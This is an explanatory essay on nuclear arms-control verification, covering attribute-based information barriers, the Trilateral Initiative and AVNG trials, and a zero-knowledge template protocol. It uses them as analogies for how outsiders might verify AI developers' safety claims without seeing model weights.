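# Information barriers and managed access in nuclear arms-control verification as models for AI

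## How to show compliance without showing the secret

Arms-control verification means checking a state's promises about its weapons. Much of it is routine counting of missiles, launchers and drums of nuclear material, but it becomes hard when the thing to check is secret. Suppose a state agrees to dismantle a thousand nuclear warheads and presents the first container. The other side wants to know that it holds a real warhead and not scrap metal in a warhead's casing. Opening the container would settle the question, but no nuclear-armed state will allow that. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, describe this as an apparent paradox, because the design information that would prove a warhead authentic is what its owner has to protect.

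AI developers face a version of the same problem. An AI model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A developer that says its model is safe will rarely hand over the weights so that others can check the claim. It may also want to hide how it trained the model and what the model can do.

In warhead verification research, the host is the party with the secret, and the inspector is the party that checks the host's claims. Both terms carry over to AI. The host may be a state or a company, and the inspector may be a rival state, an international body or an outside evaluator. A declaration is the host's statement of what it has and does, which the inspector then checks. A hoax object is a fake that the host presents as a genuine warhead.

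How closely AI verification resembles nuclear verification is disputed. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that both involve rules that bind companies as well as governments, sensitive information, adversaries with large resources, and nationwide stocks of equipment with civilian and military uses. But Baker expected states to pay less for verification in AI, because in 2023 they gave AI security a fairly low priority. The report's qualified optimism applies only to training models on large numbers of specialised chips.

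### A developer that outsiders cannot test

When a company sells access to a model, outsiders can at least test it for dangerous abilities and publish what they find. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) set out to offer no such access. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross. On its website, SSI announces "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), and plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety "always remains ahead". Sutskever said in 2024 that the company would do nothing else until it had built one, and that by safe he meant "safe like nuclear safety", as GZERO Media reported.

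The plan has since loosened a little. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever still spoke of a "straight shot" but, according to The Decoder, conceded that a gradual release might be necessary to show society how powerful AI is. In July 2026 the company still had no product or revenue. It was valued at $32 billion, though, and had a new investment from the chipmaker Nvidia, which SSI said would multiply its computing power tenfold within twelve months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). A month later, one of SSI's investors said that a first language model was days away, according to *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026), an article that otherwise rests largely on rumour. No launch had been reported by early December 2026. A launch would let outsiders test the released model, but not anything the company kept back.

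SSI has let one outsider, Nvidia, see its secret research. Nvidia said that it invested after gaining this rare access and that SSI had reached significant milestones, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). SSI can evidently show its work when it has a reason to. But Nvidia had access as an investor and supplier, and it assessed SSI's progress. As of July 2026, anyone who wanted to check whether safety had in fact stayed ahead had no notable model to test or notable paper to read.

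### What a warhead gives away

States keep warhead designs secret for two main reasons: an inspector from a country without nuclear weapons might learn how to build one, and an inspector from a nuclear-armed country might learn how the warhead is laid out and where it is vulnerable. Careless disclosure to an international team could also put the host in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which forbids the five nuclear powers it recognises from helping any other state make a bomb.

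A closed container does not hide everything about the plutonium inside, because some of its radiation passes through the walls. Plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of one element with different masses. Bomb designers want plutonium-239 and as little plutonium-240 as possible; weapons-grade plutonium contains less than about 7% plutonium-240. Each isotope emits gamma rays (a very energetic form of light) at its own fixed energies. A detector that sorts the rays by energy produces a spectrum with a peak for each emission, and the relative heights of the peaks give the isotopic mix. The spectrum also gives the time since the plutonium was last purified, because americium-241 builds up as plutonium ages and produces its own peaks. Surrounding material absorbs low-energy gamma rays more than high-energy ones, so distortions in the spectrum give clues about what surrounds the plutonium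 and how thick it is.

The mass of the plutonium can be estimated from the neutrons it emits. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split spontaneously, and a gram of the isotope gives off roughly 1,000 neutrons a second in this way. These neutrons escape from the whole volume of the metal, whereas the metal absorbs most of the gamma rays from its own interior, so gamma-ray measurements mainly reflect the outer layer. For example, an object that emits 240,000 such neutrons a second holds about 240 grams of plutonium-240. If the gamma rays show that this isotope makes up 6% of the plutonium, the total is about 4 kilograms. A real calculation has to correct for neutrons that split further atoms on their way out, and that correction depends on the shape of the metal, which the host also wants to hide.

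An inspector who records the full measurement gets strong evidence that the object is a warhead, but also learns part of its design. Arms-control specialists have two broad solutions. They have built information barriers for inspecting objects. These take the measurement but release only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. For buildings, they have negotiated managed access, which lets inspectors enter under limits that both sides accept. AI evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, raise the same difficulty. The inspector may need only a score, but the full record of the test, including every answer the model gave, may reveal abilities that the developer wanted to keep secret.

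### What the treaties verify

Negotiators have mostly avoided the warhead problem by choosing easier things to check. The largest system is the safeguards that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. All but ten states have promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. They declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors then measure samples of it, compare buildings with their plans and keep facilities under surveillance. The inspectors aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" in good time, and the agency sets that quantity at 8 kilograms for plutonium. To look for undeclared facilities, the agency relies on tips from national intelligence services and on its own more limited information. It can follow up a suspicion much more easily if the state has accepted an extra agreement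 called an Additional Protocol.

The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited weapons that were ready for use. Under the early treaties, each side watched the other by satellite and presumably through spies. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, START in 1991 and New START in 2010, they also told each other the number, type and location of everything the treaty covered, and sent inspectors to check, mostly with simple measurements. The inspectors checked missiles and bombers, as Vavrek and colleagues point out for New START. Nobody had to prove that a particular warhead was real. A missile is large and hard to hide, and its owner reveals little by letting a foreign inspector measure it from the outside.

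New START, the last of these treaties, lapsed on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Its inspections had stopped in March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and never resumed. Lewis and Stein (2026) noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that the two countries had no bilateral limit on strategic arms for the first time in decades. There was reportedly a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended, no talks were under way, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. At the end of September there was still no replacement treaty, and the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).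 In November, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), but this article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik describes no agreed limits.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapon and is in some ways a closer model for AI. Its members declare their stocks and the commercial plants that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit both. Much of the equipment that makes pesticides could also make nerve agents, and the plants' owners have trade secrets, so the negotiators had to write rules for inspecting a plant without revealing those secrets. Any member may also request a short-notice inspection of any site in another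 member's territory.

Baker reviewed the nuclear verification systems, including the network of about 300 sensor stations that detects nuclear tests, and found no known major failure in the strongest version of each. This record is encouraging but limited, because those versions faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and undetected violations would not be counted. Weaker predecessors did fail. IAEA inspectors who concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. The record also covers only counting missiles, accounting for material and detecting explosions. It includes no case of inspectors confirming that a sealed object was a genuine warhead, so the techniques most often proposed as models for AI are the least tested in practice.

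*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026), by two specialists in nuclear policy, argues that AI thinkers seem to move freely between two major kinds of nuclear verification. The first is verification within a state, which the IAEA carries out to establish that a civilian nuclear programme is in fact civilian. A state that refuses safeguards or breaks them is out of compliance. The second is arms-control verification, which takes place between states. It has no general form, because the parties agree a protocol to suit what they have promised each other, and each then judges whether the other is complying. The protocol can be extremely intrusive, as under the INF Treaty, or work entirely at a distance, like the sensor network for nuclear tests.

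Under safeguards, a standing international agency inspects states that have given up nuclear weapons, and the secrets at stake are largely commercial. Between nuclear rivals, each side both hosts and inspects, and a leak could help an enemy. Panda and McKeon say that writers on AI usually borrow the IAEA safeguards model for overseeing the computing power used inside a country. A treaty between the United States and China to limit AI training would call for verification between rivals. An evaluator who works inside an AI company under contract fits neither model well, since the company can usually decide whom to admit and on what terms. Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been more political than technological, and they expect the same in AI.

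### Three tests of a protocol

Whatever the setting, there is a standard way to judge a verification procedure. Vavrek and colleagues set out three requirements for warheads:

- **Completeness:** the procedure accepts every genuine item.
- **Soundness:** it raises an alarm on every hoax.
- **Information security:** with an honest host, it reveals nothing except whether the item is genuine.

An inspection method should accept every real warhead (completeness), reject fakes (soundness), and reveal nothing secret. Meeting two of these requirements is easy. A box with a green light wired permanently on accepts every real warhead and leaks nothing, but it also accepts fakes. Opening the warhead is complete and sound, but it reveals the secrets inside. Meeting all three is hard, and Vavrek and colleagues wrote in 2018 that several decades of research had produced no technology that did so.

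Soundness is the most open-ended of the three, because the host chooses the hoax. It might build an object of the right shape from cheaper material, such as reactor-grade plutonium instead of weapons-grade. Or it might use the right material in a useless form, such as rough slabs instead of a warhead's precisely made shells. A procedure that catches one of these can miss the other. There is also a tradeoff between soundness and completeness, because radiation counts vary randomly between measurements. A stricter pass mark catches more hoaxes but also rejects more real warheads, and each false alarm may amount to accusing a government of fraud.

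The protection applies only to an honest host, meaning one that presents what it declared. If a host presents a fake, the inspector may learn something about it.

The same three requirements apply fairly directly to AI. A complete procedure passes every model that meets the agreed rule. A sound one fails every model that breaks it, including a model that the developer has specially prepared for the test. A secure one gives the inspector the result but no information about weights, training methods or other abilities. Security is harder to achieve when the inspector reports how capable a model is, because that result may be something the developer needs to keep secret, whereas confirming that a warhead is genuine reveals only what the host has already declared.

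Two ideas from cryptography come up in both fields. A commitment is a digital fingerprint of some data. The host hands over the fingerprint in advance, which does not in itself reveal the data but lets inspectors detect any later change, because the altered data would no longer match. A state could, for instance, hand over a fingerprint for every entry in its list of warheads and disclose only the entries that inspectors picked for a visit. A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure that convinces the inspector that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

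### Five sample claims

"Our AI is safe" can mean several different things, and a technique that would verify one may be useless for another. These five cover most of the possible meanings.

1. **The model scored below a danger threshold.** Host and inspector agree on an evaluation, for example of skill at breaking into computer systems, and fix a level in advance. Baker gives a possible treaty rule of this type, under which developers would have to stop a large training run if the model's offensive cyber capabilities reached a set level. The nearest nuclear equivalent is a check that an object contains more than an agreed mass of plutonium.

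2. **The model tested is the model in use.** A developer could submit a mild version for testing and run a stronger one. Warhead inspectors have the same worry about the container they measured on Monday and the one that reaches the dismantling hall on Friday.

3. **No undeclared large training run took place.** A training run is the process that produces a model's weights, and for the largest models it occupies thousands of specialised chips. This claim is about an absence. Examining a declared model, however thoroughly, cannot establish it, and the IAEA's early failures were of this kind.

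4. **The company followed its own safety rules.** Here the inspector has to check what people did over months: whether they ran the required tests before a release, who saw the results, and who had the authority to say no. The evidence is in records, messages and interviews more than in the model.

5. **The model is safe.** There is no agreed measurement for this and no agreed definition. The claim also reaches into the future, to uses and situations that nobody has tried. Arms-control inspectors have never had to certify anything so broad; they report on whether a state has kept to specified limits, and leave its intentions to others. SSI's promise that its safety will always remain ahead is a claim of this sort.

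## Measuring a warhead and reporting only pass or fail

The attribute method tests an item for a few properties that a genuine warhead should have, rather than establishing directly that it is a warhead. The host and inspector agree on these properties beforehand, for example that the item contains more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. A detector records gamma rays and neutrons from the closed container. A sealed computer compares the readings with the agreed limits, shows a green or red light for each property, and erases the readings. Johnson (2000), in *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives*, compares this to the duck test, in which anything that looks, walks and quacks like a duck counts as one.

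Giving the inspector the readings would be simpler. A group of American physicists got such readings in 1989, and what happened to their data helps explain why governments prefer lights that show only pass or fail.

### The Black Sea experiment

In July 1989 the Soviet cruiser Slava lay at anchor off Yalta with one nuclear-armed cruise missile aboard. The US government maintained that limits on such missiles at sea could not be verified, and the Soviet government wanted to show that they could. It let five physicists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, place a gamma-ray detector on the launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the warhead. According to Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the US government discouraged the trip because it might lead to a Soviet request to visit an American warship. Cochran (2011),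 in *The Black Sea Experiment*, recalls that a KGB officer stood over the team to enforce a ten-minute limit. The team collected about 24 minutes of data by adding set-up and calibration periods before the official count.

Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, found gamma-ray peaks from uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main ingredients of nuclear weapons. They also found traces of uranium-232, which forms in reactors, so the Soviet Union must have been enriching uranium recovered from used reactor fuel. They estimated that the plutonium was about 4% plutonium-240, compared with a typical 6% in American weapons-grade material. According to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990), the team was surprised that all the uranium seemed to be highly enriched and that there was almost no heavy metal between it and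 the detector, since a few millimetres of lead would have absorbed most of the uranium's low-energy gamma rays.

The physicists then tried to work backwards from the spectrum to the design. They modelled the warhead as a set of nested layers and adjusted the layers until the predicted gamma rays matched the measured ones. Models with anywhere from 3 to 6 kilograms of plutonium and 3 to 10 centimetres of explosive fitted the spectrum, because a change in one layer could make up for a change in another. Fetter and colleagues concluded that a measurement of under an hour, from a few positions, could not reveal sensitive design details.

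Russian weapons laboratories disputed this, with some justification. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, started with a library of American warhead designs and looked for the parameters that best fitted the same spectrum. Cochran heard that they had identified the warhead as a two-stage "oralloy burner" (oralloy is weapons jargon for highly enriched uranium). He thought the finding was interesting but harmless to Soviet security. Still, people who already knew how to build warheads had learned more from the data than people who did not, and an inspector from a rival nuclear power would have the same knowledge. A host therefore cannot determine what a spectrum reveals without knowing what the other side already knows.

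Fetter and colleagues suggested a limited remedy, a detector that would collect gamma rays only in a few narrow energy bands. Governments went further and hid the whole measurement.

### Inside the machine

In the late 1990s, specialists from the United States, Russia and the IAEA drew up requirements for a machine, called AVNG, that would do this. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue et al., 2001) describes how it was meant to work.

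An operator places the container in a shielded chamber with a gamma-ray detector, like the one used on the Slava, and a neutron counter that records how many neutrons arrive close together. An atom that splits gives off several neutrons at once, so this pattern helps to separate them from stray neutrons and to correct for atoms that other neutrons have split. Shielded cables carry the signals to a locked metal cabinet, where simple computers calculate the isotope ratio from the gamma rays and combine it with the neutron count to get the mass. Another unit compares each figure with its threshold and switches on the lights outside through one-way data connections.

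The designers left out every part they could. The computers have no hard drives, their software is stored on chips that can't be rewritten, and the readings are held in memory that is erased when the power goes off. The operator has a few push buttons and no keyboard. A separate circuit, the "security watchdog", monitors the machine for intrusion and cuts the power if someone opens a door during a secret measurement, which erases the readings.

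The inspector needs a reason to trust the lights, so the machine has an open mode in which the inspector can measure a non-secret piece of plutonium and see all the raw data on a monitor. In secure mode, only the lights work. Nothing but the power supply connects the watchdog to the measuring equipment, so the equipment receives no signal indicating which mode is on and should behave the same way in both. The design leaves open who should build the machine and how each side can check it for hidden tricks, which turned out to be a large problem.

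Secrecy also made the machine hard to repair. The first two American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but disappeared in open mode, where their engineers could have diagnosed them. Langner and colleagues proposed showing error codes only to the host, through another one-way connection.

### The Trilateral Initiative

The plans for AVNG came out of the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA ran from 1996 to 2002. After the Cold War, both countries had more weapons plutonium than they needed. They could already place some of it under IAEA inspection voluntarily, and the United States had offered 2 tonnes of plutonium and 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in 1993. But a country could withdraw such material whenever it liked. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project throughout, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that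 the new system was meant to make the commitment irreversible and to cover material still in a secret form, such as warhead parts.

The participants considered four levels of ambition, ranging from accepting only material that was no longer secret to tracking warheads from the moment they came off their missiles. They chose to accept secret forms of plutonium without trying to establish that these were warheads or warhead parts. This made the task much easier, because the machine would only need to confirm that a container held a substantial amount of weapons plutonium.

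They looked first for a measurement whose raw results would be harmless, and did not find one. Every method the IAEA already used could reveal weapon secrets, as Cliff and colleagues report. So the participants settled on an information barrier and three attributes:

- The container holds plutonium.
- It holds less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239.
- The mass of plutonium is above an agreed minimum.

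The minimum was to differ between facilities, and in late 2001 the parties had still not fixed it.

In 2002 the joint working group reported that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. The group was judging its own work, and its verdict was somewhat generous. Cliff and colleagues list questions that were still open when the project closed, including how an inspector could be sure that nobody had tampered with the equipment.

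The system was never used, mainly for political reasons. The United States wanted both countries to submit similar amounts of plutonium in similar forms, but it planned to submit whole warhead cores and Russia wanted to melt its cores into 2-kilogram balls. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement and did not get it. Shea says a separate plutonium deal between the two countries in 2000 also drew attention away from the project. They still came close to a model agreement in November 2001, before the new Bush and Putin administrations stopped the work.

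### Trials at Los Alamos and Sarov

American scientists showed a first prototype at Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, in June 1999. The more important trial came on 16 August 2000, when a Russian delegation watched a second machine measure a real pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. The machine confirmed that the pit had the declared characteristics of weapons plutonium and released no classified information, according to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*. It tested six attributes:

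| Attribute | Threshold | What it should exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Characteristic gamma-ray peaks clearly above background | Other radioactive material |
| Isotope ratio | Plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1 | Reactor-grade plutonium |
| Mass | Above 500 grams | Small samples |
| Age | Last purified before 1997 | Newly produced plutonium |
| No oxide | No combined neutron and gamma-ray signs of oxide | Plutonium powder |
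| Symmetry | No group of neutron detectors more than 15% from the average | Scrap and irregular pieces |

The list depended partly on what the instruments could measure. A pit is made of metal, but no radiation measurement can prove directly that plutonium of unknown shape is metallic, so the designers tested for the absence of oxide. They had also hoped to test for gallium, which weapon makers add to plutonium to stabilise it. Johnson reports that they gave this up because their detectors could not clearly detect gallium even in pieces known to contain it.

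Before measuring the pit, the operators measured two unclassified pieces of plutonium with the full data on display. Afterwards the Russians chose one of these to be measured again in secure mode, a sensible check that the lights would show the same result. But the trial was better evidence that the barrier protected secrets than that it would detect cheating, because the Americans had supplied both the machine and the pit, and neither of the other two pieces was a fake built to fool the machine.

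Russia built its own version under a contract between the two countries' weapons laboratories. Scientists demonstrated it in June 2009 at Sarov, home of a Russian weapons laboratory. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes a machine that tested for the three Trilateral attributes, with a mass threshold of 2 kilograms. It showed the correct lights for every item. A 3.5-kilogram piece of plutonium with a ratio of 0.07 got three green lights. The operators also measured 1-kilogram pieces with ratios of 0.07 and 0.25, and an "imitator" that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The machine shut down as it should when they opened a door in secure mode, pressed the emergency stop or cut the mains power.

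The American observers were not allowed into the room. They sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site, spoke to the operators by telephone and watched a video each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they handed over an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording. At one point they chose which piece the operators would measure next.

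The results are good, but the items were easy to classify. The laboratory had made a fourth piece of plutonium whose mass of 2 kilograms and ratio of 0.10 were right at the two thresholds, but Kondratov and colleagues describe no measurement of it. The only plutonium measured in secure mode was a piece that should fail on two of the three attributes.

Such a machine has never been used under an arms-control agreement. As of May 2026, no state had even tried, under such an agreement, to confirm to another party that it had dismantled its nuclear weapons, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026).

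### One container, three lights

Suppose a host presents a container and declares that it holds a warhead core. The core contains 4 kilograms of plutonium, 6% of it plutonium-240 and the rest plutonium-239. These figures are illustrative, but the thresholds are the ones from Sarov.

The gamma-ray detector finds the peaks of plutonium, so the first light turns green. The heights of the peaks give a ratio of 6 to 94, or about 0.064, which is below 0.1, so the second light turns green too. The machine combines this ratio with the neutron count to calculate a mass of 4 kilograms, and the third light turns green. The machine then erases all these figures.

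The inspector now knows that the container holds more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, with a ratio below 0.1. They do not know whether it holds 2.1 kilograms or 6, or what shape the plutonium is. Nor do they know whether it is a warhead core, as other contents would produce the same lights:

| Contents of the container | Plutonium present | Ratio below 0.1 | More than 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead core, 4 kg, ratio 0.064 | Green | Green | Green |
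| Rough slabs of the same plutonium, 2.5 kg | Green | Green | Green |
| Reactor-grade plutonium, 4 kg, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Green |
| Small piece of weapons-grade plutonium, 1 kg | Green | Green | Red |

The machine is working correctly when it passes the slabs. They have all three properties that the two sides agreed to test.

### Where to set the thresholds

Even the choice of threshold can involve secrets. The United States has published its definition of weapons-grade plutonium, but Russia treats its own as sensitive. The designers of the 2000 machine therefore chose a ratio of 0.1, which refers to neither country's definition. Johnson points out that this also left a comfortable margin for error. American weapons-grade plutonium has a ratio of about 0.06 and reactor-grade plutonium about 0.25, so a reading could be off by 10% and still give the correct result. The drawback is that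 plutonium with 9% plutonium-240 would also pass, although the American definition stops at about 7%.

The 500-gram threshold for mass was much looser. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, suggest that its designers may have been allowing for undeclared shielding, which would make a real warhead seem lighter. A simpler explanation is that the US government had declassified that every American pit containing plutonium has at least 500 grams of it, and a higher threshold would have revealed something new.

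A threshold this loose makes it easier to cheat. The host in the example could cut one 4-kilogram core into seven pieces of about 570 grams, put each in its own container and get credit for seven warheads. With a threshold of 2 kilograms, the same core could pass as only one warhead. Göttsche and Kirchner warn that a check no longer identifies warheads if its threshold is too far from the true value.

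Setting the threshold close to the true value causes other problems. If the host agrees to a threshold of 3.9 kilograms, the inspector learns the minimum mass of a core almost exactly. Some genuine cores will also fail. With a typical measurement error of 5%, a 4-kilogram core would read below 3.9 kilograms about three times in ten.

Several pass-or-fail tests with loose thresholds can reveal as much as one test with a tight threshold. An inspector who knows that a core weighs between 1 and 9 kilograms could ask whether it is above 5, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 3 or above 7. Each answer halves the range, so five would narrow it to a quarter of a kilogram. Host and inspector therefore have to fix the thresholds in advance and limit how often anyone can change them. An AI developer that agrees to report only whether its model passed a hacking test would need the same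 protection if the evaluator could move the pass mark and run the test again.

Even a single pass-or-fail light can leak information. In *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues point out that a result reveals nothing about a secret only if the two are statistically independent. This is hard to achieve because what the inspector wants to know is usually related to what the host wants to hide. They simulated a machine that checks for an item containing caesium-137 and one of two other isotopes, where the host wants to hide which of the two it is. The machine counts gamma rays in one energy band and reports "valid" if the count falls within a set range. With a wide range, the answer could reveal nearly 0.8 of a bit about the hidden isotope, and a full bit would identify it. This figure is for the worst case, in which the inspector's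 prior beliefs make the answer as revealing as possible. An inspector who had narrowed the possibilities to one object that would pass and another that would fail could tell from the light which one it was.

Reinhardt and colleagues suggest that a narrow range might be a reasonable design for their example, because it leaked very little and still gave the inspector some evidence about whether the item was genuine. At their count rates, however, a range that narrow would reject a genuine item more than four times in ten.

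The usual response is to keep each threshold loose and add more attributes, so that a fake has to pass every test at once and each answer reveals little. Adding attributes can help. In Johnson's example, plutonium recovered from dismantled pits would be weapons-grade, old, plentiful and possibly metallic, so of the attributes he considers, only shape would reliably distinguish it from an intact pit. Later American plans added the mass of high explosive, which bare slabs of plutonium would lack. They also added uranium, which is harder to measure because a little shielding absorbs most of its gamma rays.

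But the host can still read a longer list of attributes. Vavrek and colleagues object that the list may be incomplete, so a hoax object could pass every test. The symmetry test in the 2000 machine would catch a heap of scrap but presumably not a plain metal cylinder standing upright in the chamber.

The attributes also depend on one another in ways that a cheat could exploit. The mass figure relies on the isotope reading, which mainly reflects the outer layer and so, as Göttsche and Kirchner note, is misleading when the isotope mix varies inside the object. Suppose a kilogram of reactor-grade plutonium, with 17% plutonium-240, is hidden inside a kilogram of weapons-grade plutonium, with 6%. If the outer layer absorbed nearly all the gamma rays from inside, the machine would classify the whole object as weapons-grade. The neutron count would indicate 230 grams of plutonium-240, and dividing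 that by 6% would give a mass of nearly 4 kilograms, when the true mass is 2 kilograms.

How much a hoax matters depends on what the host has promised. A container of rough slabs of weapons-grade plutonium would have been acceptable under the Trilateral Initiative, because the aim was to lock up plutonium. Under a treaty to dismantle warheads, the same container would let the host keep a warhead that it claimed to have destroyed. To detect this, an inspector needs evidence of how the material is arranged. The more promising approach is to compare the object with a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine.

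## Comparing a warhead with a trusted one without recording either

A template measurement compares an item with a trusted reference item. The two sides measure the reference in detail, for example by imaging it with neutrons, then measure each later item in the same way and look for differences. The inspector therefore doesn't need a list of the properties that make something a warhead. Rough slabs of plutonium would fail because their image would look nothing like a warhead core's. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a template can also distinguish one type of warhead from another and show that material is missing.

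The drawback of using a template is that the template is itself secret. An attribute machine can erase its readings as soon as it displays the result, but a template machine has to keep the reference measurement for the next warhead, perhaps for years. Because that measurement describes the weapon in detail, the host will not let the inspector keep it. But if the host keeps it, the host could replace it with a measurement of a fake. In 2012 Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton and Boaz Barak of Microsoft Research proposed a way to compare two objects without recording an image of either.

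### Marbles in buckets

They explained the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that both contain the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair she chooses a large number at random and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine of the pairs, counts the marbles and confirms that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into the first bucket of the remaining pair and the other bag into the second, and Bob counts the marbles in each bucket.

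If the totals are equal, the bags very probably held the same number. Alice could have cheated by rigging one pair to make up for a difference between the bags, but there was only a one-in-ten chance that Bob would leave that pair until last. He can't work out how many marbles were in the bags, because he never learned how many were in the last two buckets at the start.

In the warhead version, detectors replace the buckets and neutrons replace the marbles. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's next version, described in their paper *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, is simpler in one respect. The host chooses each detector's starting number, rather than setting it at random, so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total, which both sides know in advance.

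### The protocol step by step

The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of a liquid that is above its boiling point but has not yet boiled. When a fast neutron strikes a droplet, the droplet can turn into a visible bubble. New bubbles add to those already there. The tubes have no electronics for either side to tamper with.

1. The inspector picks a reference warhead at a base where the host keeps weapons ready for use. The host puts it in a sealed container, along with the warheads that it wants to have checked in containers of their own.
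2. The two sides agree on a number N, which is how many bubbles a detector would collect during the measurement if nothing stood in the beam.
3. The inspector announces which way the containers should face and where the detectors should go.
4. The host works out the number of bubbles, T, that each detector would collect behind a genuine warhead. In private, it exposes that detector to neutrons until it holds about N − T bubbles, then covers it so that nobody can count them.
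5. The inspector chooses which set of preloaded detectors goes behind the reference and which goes behind the item under test.
6. The host exposes both items to the neutron beam, and each side monitors the dose.
7. The two sides count the bubbles. If the item matches the reference, every detector should hold about N.

The preloaded detectors form a negative of the warhead's image, and the measurement adds the positive to make a uniform grey. Until the measurement is made, the host has to guard the detectors as closely as the warhead's design, because anyone who could count the N − T bubbles in each detector could work out T.

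### Why the totals reveal nothing

The average total is N, which the inspector already knew. But the totals also vary at random, and their spread could reveal T. Counts of random, independent events such as neutron strikes follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean. If the host could put exactly N − T bubbles in a detector every time, all the variation in the total would come from the measurement. The variance of the total would then be T, and an inspector who saw enough totals could estimate T from their spread.

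The host avoids this by making the preload random too. If the preload follows a Poisson distribution with mean N − T and the measurement follows one with mean T, the probability that the total is k is:

$$P(k)=\sum_{j=0}^{k}\frac{e^{-(N-T)}(N-T)^{k-j}}{(k-j)!}\cdot\frac{e^{-T}\,T^{j}}{j!}=\frac{e^{-N}}{k!}\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{k}{j}(N-T)^{k-j}\,T^{j}=\frac{e^{-N}N^{k}}{k!}$$

Here j is the number of bubbles from the measurement, and the sum runs over every way of reaching k. By the binomial theorem, the last sum equals (N − T + T)^k, or N^k, so T cancels out. The total therefore follows a Poisson distribution with mean N, whatever the warhead looks like. The inspector could have generated equally informative numbers on a computer without measuring the warhead.

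If N is 5,000 and a genuine warhead would let through enough neutrons to form 2,000 bubbles in a certain detector, the host preloads that detector with about 3,000. With a genuine warhead, the total is about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 71, the square root of 5,000. If the host presents a fake that lets through enough neutrons for 2,300 bubbles, the total is about 5,300, which is about four standard deviations too high. Chance alone would produce such an excess less than once in 50,000 readings. A longer exposure makes the test more sensitive. With four times as many neutrons, the excess would be 1,200, more than eight times the new standard deviation of 141.

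An inspector can also detect a fake from many small differences, even if none is conclusive alone. Glaser and colleagues simulated this with the British Test Object, a set of nested shells and rings that weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging equipment, which contains 7.75 kilograms of tungsten and no nuclear material. For the fake, they replaced the tungsten with lead. They set N at 1,000 and set the pass mark so that 5% of genuine items would fail and need a second test. With about 65 detectors, a simple test based on squared differences from N missed the fake less than 1% of the time.

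### Why the inspector chooses

A dishonest host could prepare a second negative to match its fake. If the detectors carrying that negative went behind the fake, and those carrying the reference's negative went behind the reference, every total would come to N. The inspector's choice in step 5 is meant to prevent this. With two items and two sets of detectors, the inspector will pair each item with the other's negative half the time, and both items will then produce totals that differ from N. If the two sides repeat the test with fresh detectors, a cheat has one chance in four of passing twice and one in 32 of passing five times.

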